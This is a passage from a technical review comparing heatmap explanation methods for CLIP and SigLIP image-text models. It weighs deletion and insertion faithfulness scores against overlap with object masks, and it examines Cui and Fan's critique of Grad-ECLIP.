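| Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights | 0.2535 | 0.3715 | 0.1827 | 0.1735 | 83.6% | 33.1% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.2464 | 0.3838 | 0.1550 | 0.2056 | 89.0% | 28.7% |
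| CCI | 0.1809 | 0.4175 | 0.0677 | 0.2224 | | |

(The older methods' scores in the CCI paper match the earlier ones to the last rounded digit. They are almost certainly the same measurements, so the table contains one run of each method and not two.)

CLIP Surgery beats raw attention on both ImageNet tests and both overlap scores, so better agreement with masks doesn't have to reduce faithfulness. The two kinds of measure mostly agree on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues subtract each method's deletion score from its insertion score. Ranking the nine rows in their comparison by this difference gives the same order as ranking them by the pointing game, except that MaskCLIP and the method of Chefer and colleagues swap places. This fits the evidence from background swaps that the object usually determines the label. If it does, a map that misses the object will usually fail a deletion test too.

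Mask IoU and deletion score no longer agree among the better methods. CLIP Surgery has the highest mask IoU, but its deletion score is 0.065 worse than Grad-ECLIP's. Someone choosing between the two by mask IoU would pick the method whose top-ranked pixels have less effect on CLIP's output.

On COCO, CLIP Surgery has the worst deletion score of all the methods listed (0.2381), behind even raw attention, which gives the same map for every text. By insertion minus deletion, it ranks eighth of nine. This may be partly because a caption such as "a dog is playing with frisbee" names two objects and an activity, whereas Li and colleagues designed CLIP Surgery around lists of class names, where each text has one region to outline.

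None of these comparisons includes a random ranking, so the weaker results are hard to judge. Raw attention's insertion score on ImageNet is 0.134 below its deletion score, but that may not be worse than chance. Because the tests stop halfway, the insertion pictures never show more of the original than the deletion pictures do, so subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score will make any poor ranking look bad.

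### Overlap as a rationalisation

Zhao and colleagues describe their overlap tests as "mainly a rationalization of the CLIP prediction" and not as a measure of faithfulness. They seem to mean that the tests check whether the map looks like a sensible reason for the prediction. Akter and colleagues make the same distinction for medical scans.

The overlap scores also rank the methods differently. CLIP Surgery has the best mask IoU, but only 39.8% of its total heat falls on the object, compared with 60.0% for Grad-ECLIP. CLIP Surgery gets a high IoU because its thresholded maps cover objects well, but the share of heat on the object also depends on how much faint heat remains elsewhere.

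Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their maps help people predict CLIP's behavior, which overlap and deletion tests can't measure. They gave 34 participants pictures with two captions each and asked which caption CLIP would score higher. Each person judged five pictures without heatmaps and then five with Grad-ECLIP's heatmaps. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0%, about 0.6 more correct answers out of five.

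The result is encouraging but weak. Participants always saw the pictures with heatmaps last, so practice could explain some of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.066. The participants also didn't see CLIP Surgery's maps, so the study can't show whether a map tuned to masks would have helped them less.

### Why CLIP Surgery trails on deletion

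Zhao and colleagues attribute CLIP Surgery's poor deletion score to how evenly its heatmaps colour the object. If every patch on a bird has nearly the same high value, the test deletes those patches in a nearly arbitrary order. It may then remove a wing long before the beak, even if CLIP depends mostly on the beak.

The repair itself could cause this evenness. Under value-value attention, each bird patch draws on the other bird patches, so their vectors probably become more alike. This is useful for outlining a bird, but it blurs the differences between the bird's parts, which a faithful map should show if CLIP used some parts more than others.

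This explanation doesn't easily account for the insertion results. If the patches' contributions added up, an arbitrary order would slow insertion as much as deletion. But CLIP Surgery and Grad-ECLIP score almost the same on ImageNet insertion, at 0.3832 and 0.3838. So either the patches interact or the two fills affect CLIP differently.

CCI is even stronger evidence that flatness alone can't ruin a deletion score. Every patch in a CCI cluster has exactly the same value, which makes the map flatter than CLIP Surgery's, yet CCI has the best deletion score in the table. Ranking the right region first probably matters more, and CLIP Surgery also leaves stray hot patches in the background.

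Grad-ECLIP allows a cleaner test of the trade-off because Zhao and colleagues also ran it without its spatial weights, the loosened attention that suppresses heat around the object. Dropping the weights raised the mask IoU from 28.7% to 33.1% but worsened the deletion score by 0.007 and the insertion score by 0.012. We would expect this if filling out the object made a map less faithful.

But Cui and Fan ran the same two versions on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and got the opposite result. Averaged over their ten steps, deletion is 0.209 without the weights and 0.228 with them, and insertion is 0.423 without and 0.388 with. So the version without the weights, which fills out the object better, won both tests. Their step size and sample differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, but if such details can reverse a result, gaps of one or two hundredths shouldn't decide which method is more faithful.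 The gap of 0.065 between CLIP Surgery and Grad-ECLIP is more convincing, though it too comes from a single run.

### The missing row for the similarity map

To measure how much faithfulness CLIP Surgery gained or lost, we need deletion and insertion scores for the original similarity map that it repairs. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues tested that map, and nobody else seems to have published these scores for it. Scores for raw attention aren't a substitute, because raw attention shows how strongly the class token attends to each patch, regardless of the text.

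Grad-CAM is more similar because it also builds its map from patch tokens, though from one layer earlier. Li and colleagues found that with this encoder it also favours the background. In the pointing game, its hottest point misses the object in more than 80% of images.

If CLIP relied on the regions that Grad-CAM highlights, deleting them should hurt CLIP more than deleting the regions that CLIP Surgery highlights. On ImageNet it hurts less, with deletion scores of 0.3417 for Grad-CAM and 0.3115 for CLIP Surgery (lower means more damage). Restoring Grad-CAM's regions, the insertion test, also helps CLIP much less. This is evidence that heatmaps highlighting the background are wrong, and it doesn't depend on segmentation masks. The COCO results are mixed, since Grad-CAM does better on deletion and worse on insertion.

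The similarity map could still behave differently from Grad-CAM, which would be easy to test by deleting patches from hottest to coldest, then repeating the test in the opposite order. The second order would test RCLIP, the reversed map, because reversing a map reverses its ranking. If CLIP failed much sooner when the coldest patches were deleted first, the reversed map would be the better guide to what CLIP uses.

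Adding CLIP Surgery's changes one at a time would then show which ones help. A test of the subtraction step needs to track the raw score as well as accuracy, because the heat it removes may mark regions that contributed to the score without affecting the choice of label.

### Maps of a computation that CLIP doesn't run

CLIP Surgery's map comes from a second path that runs beside the original network, and only the original path produces the score, so the map can't be a record of how CLIP reached that score. If someone edited the second path so that every bird patch came out as zero, the bird would disappear from the map, but CLIP would still label the picture "water ouzel" with the same score.

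The map still depends on CLIP, because the second path takes its input from the original tokens. If CLIP's early layers failed to register the bird, the map would probably miss it too. The map shows what someone could read from CLIP's features at each position, which is useful for segmentation, but not which of those features the class token used.

MaskCLIP stays closer to how CLIP computes the score. CLIP's class token uses the value vectors that MaskCLIP starts from, but weights them by attention, which MaskCLIP leaves out. This omission is serious because Liu and colleagues found that, without the attention, value vectors on the object matched its name no better than those elsewhere. Still, starting from vectors that CLIP uses may help explain why MaskCLIP does better than CLIP Surgery on deletion in both datasets, despite a lower mask IoU. CLIP Surgery does better on ImageNet insertion.

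A method can alter the computation and still be faithful. CCI also alters it, by blocking attention, but then compares the altered score with the original one. We can learn something about the original model from the difference, at least if the blocking does no unrelated damage. The problem is presenting a map of the altered network as a map of the original.

### Cui and Fan's objection to Grad-ECLIP

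Cui and Fan argue that Grad-ECLIP does this, because it merges the twelve heads of CLIP's last attention layer into one. On 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set with the same labels as ImageNet, merging the heads reduced CLIP's accuracy from 55.90% to 2.22%.

They also compared the scores for two pictures and their texts. The original CLIP gave the correct pairs 29.10 and 35.06 and the mismatched pairs 16.26 and 14.11. The single-head version gave the correct pairs about 17.5 each and gave its highest score, 22.53, to a mismatched pair.

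Cui and Fan propose two principles:

- An explanation should be faithful to the original model. It is best not to change the model, and any stand-in has to behave almost identically.
- An explanation should match the model's performance. If a model sees hardly any connection between a picture and a text, a clean map of the right object is suspicious.

The first principle is sound, and an accuracy of 2.22% badly violates it. But the heatmap is probably less damaged than that figure suggests. Merging the heads changes only how the last layer mixes the patches' values. Those values, and everything in the eleven earlier layers, are the same as in the original CLIP.

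The deletion tests also run on the original model, not the damaged single-head version. In Cui and Fan's tests, CLIP labels about 71% of the intact pictures correctly, which the single-head version couldn't do. On ImageNet, Grad-ECLIP's ranking predicts the original model's behaviour better than the ranking from any other method in the table except CCI. So the map's performance gives us some reason to trust it, even though Zhao and colleagues' derivation doesn't.

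Zhao and colleagues judged their twelve-head Grad-ECLIP maps only by looking at examples, so the obvious experiment is to test them on deletion and insertion. If they did better than the single-head maps, their extra heat around the object would be evidence that CLIP uses context the single-head maps don't show.

The second principle is harder to accept, because a normalised heatmap shows where the support for a score lies, not how strong it is. A weak match can therefore have a clean map. Cui and Fan also decide by eye that Grad-ECLIP's maps look too good, which is a judgement of plausibility. But a more modest version of the principle seems right, which is that a faithful map has to change if the model is changed in a way that alters which regions it relies on.

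### Gradients and actual attention

Cui and Fan's most serious objection for the dispute about backgrounds rests on a short proof that Grad-ECLIP's map, without its spatial weights, consists of the gradients of the score with respect to the class token's attention weights. Each value therefore measures how quickly the score would rise if the class token gave that patch slightly more attention, rather than how much the patch contributed with the attention it actually got.

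Suppose the class token gives 0.01 of its attention to the bird and 0.60 to the water, and the gradients are 0.50 for the bird and 0.05 for the water. Multiplying attention by gradient gives an estimated contribution of 0.005 for the bird and 0.030 for the water. A map made from the gradients alone would show the bird ten times as hot as the water. CLIP relied mostly on the water, but the map highlights the bird because extra attention there would have raised the score more. Cui and Fan think this is why Grad-ECLIP's maps look good.

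If this happens often, Grad-ECLIP's good pointing-game score is poor evidence that CLIP relies on objects. The spatial weights should correct for this by reintroducing attention, but they only approximate it. Cui and Fan point out that Grad-ECLIP rescales the query and keys to length one before comparing them, which can even reverse the ranking of the keys. With a query of (1, 0), the keys (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414) have dot products of 0.8 and 1.414, so CLIP attends more to the second. After rescaling, the dot products are 0.80 and 0.71, so Grad-ECLIP gives more weight to the first.

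Their last experiment is less persuasive. They adjusted only the single-head model's attention weights to raise the score for a picture and its text. As the score rose, the map of attention times gradient improved, while Grad-ECLIP's spatial weights stayed the same. But the spatial weights couldn't have changed, because they depend on the queries and keys, which the experiment held fixed. In a working network, attention can change only if the queries or keys do.

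Cui and Fan released their preprint in September 2026, so there has been little time for a reply. Zhao and colleagues' justification for the single head predates the preprint and doesn't mention the loss of accuracy. Cui and Fan say they wrote the preprint because reviewers kept asking them to compare their own methods with Grad-ECLIP. This motive doesn't affect the proof or the accuracy figures, which other researchers can easily check.

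### A method that does well on both measures

LeGrad uses the same kind of gradient as Grad-ECLIP without spatial weights, but in every layer. At each layer $l$ it computes a score $s_l$ as if the network ended there. It takes the gradient with respect to that layer's attention weights $A_l$, sets negative values to zero, and averages over all $L$ layers:

$$E=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\partial s_l}{\partial A_l}\Big)$$

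In a twelve-layer network, CLIP never computes eleven of these scores, so LeGrad also departs from the original computation.

*LeGrad* reports both perturbation tests and overlap with marked objects. The first perturbation test removes the most important parts of the image first, which should lower accuracy quickly. The second removes the least important parts first, which should leave accuracy high. With OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, LeGrad scores 13.97 and 52.27 on these tests, compared with 22.86 and 45.26 for Grad-CAM. On OpenImages V7, its overlap with the marked objects, measured as mIoU, is 48.38, compared with 8.72 for Grad-CAM. A large gain in overlap can therefore come with a gain in faithfulness, at least as these tests measure it.

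The supplement to *LeGrad* also gives results for SigLIP. Rollout, one of the methods in this comparison, combines the attention weights of all layers without using the text.

| Method, SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Most important removed first (lower is better) | Least important removed first (higher is better) | Overlap on OpenImages V7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 25.74 | 47.81 | 0.07 |
| Raw attention | 25.85 | 44.42 | 0.09 |
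| Grad-CAM | 33.50 | 44.42 | 6.97 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 21.15 | 49.13 | 1.94 |
| LeGrad | 17.55 | 51.67 | 25.40 |

LeGrad has the best result in every column, but the ranking of the other methods depends on the measure. Grad-CAM has the second-best overlap with the marked objects but the worst result in the table when the most important parts are removed first. Rollout has almost no overlap, yet it does better than Grad-CAM on both perturbation tests.

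Rollout's result is also a reason to be careful with perturbation tests on ImageNet. Its map is the same for every label, so it can't explain why one label scored higher than another. It may still do reasonably well on these tests because an ImageNet picture usually has one main object, and damaging whatever stands out will often change the label. To show that a map explains the score for a particular text, researchers need pictures where different texts should give different maps.

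LeGrad also complicates the argument about altered computation. For ViT-L/14, using all layers instead of only the last one improved its score for removing the most important parts first from 19.95 to 15.23, where lower is better. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse with Grad-ECLIP, whose COCO deletion score worsened from 0.155 with one layer to 0.264 with all twelve. Grad-ECLIP uses the gradient of CLIP's actual final score in every layer, whereas LeGrad computes a separate score for each layer. LeGrad therefore departs further from CLIP's computation, yet it benefits more from the early layers. Such a departure is a good reason to test a map on the original model, but it doesn't prove that the map will fail.

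LeGrad's SigLIP maps also needed their own fix, which blanks out regions highlighted for "a photo of". Like CLIP Surgery's subtraction, this removes heat unrelated to the label. The supplement to *LeGrad* doesn't isolate this step's effect on the perturbation scores, so we can't tell whether the blanked regions had contributed to SigLIP's score.

### Methods that resemble or target the test

CCI has the best result in all four deletion and insertion columns, which suggests that it is the most faithful method in the table. But its advantage may come partly from how it makes its maps, which is close to the deletion test: both remove regions and measure the effect. They don't share every flaw, because CCI blocks attention and the test adds noise.

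CCI's gains are proportionally larger on deletion than on insertion, which fits the idea that this resemblance helps. On COCO, CCI cut the best earlier deletion score by more than half, from 0.1516 to 0.0677, but raised the best earlier insertion score only from 0.2097 to 0.2224. On ImageNet, its deletion score is 27% lower than Grad-ECLIP's and its insertion score is 9% higher. But because CCI also improved on insertion, a test it resembles less, the resemblance is unlikely to explain all of the gains.

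The other methods' scores come from the earlier run, so any difference in the noise or image preparation would affect only CCI's row. Agarwal and colleagues also give no overlap scores for CCI alongside the other methods. Their example maps cover objects well, but we can't tell from them whether CCI, which has the best deletion scores, outlines objects better or worse than CLIP Surgery.

Imran and Lee (2025), in *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models*, came even closer to tuning for the test. Their method, MMEL, adds information about relationships between regions to Grad-ECLIP's maps, and they chose its settings by searching for the best scores on measures of explanation quality. They report a deletion score 17.2% lower than Grad-ECLIP's and an insertion score 21.5% higher. But in their own ImageNet results for the true label, MMEL's deletion score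 is only 4.8% lower than Grad-ECLIP's (0.2346 vs. 0.2464), and its insertion score is slightly worse (0.3825 vs. 0.3838).

Even the small gain on deletion may be based on scores from different encoders. Imran and Lee say they used ViT-B/32, but their scores for Grad-ECLIP are identical to those Agarwal and colleagues list for ViT-B/16. Imran and Lee could have misnamed the encoder, since they mention 197 tokens when describing MMEL, which is the right number for ViT-B/16 but not for ViT-B/32. They report no overlap scores, despite the word "localization" in their title.

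Tuning a map on deletion scores creates the same problem as tuning it on masks, because a good result on a measure is weaker evidence if that measure was used to choose the method. Pictures with a misleading word written on them would make a fairer test, because painting over the word shows whether it caused CLIP's mistake. CLIP Surgery, Grad-ECLIP and CCI could all be tested on the same pictures.
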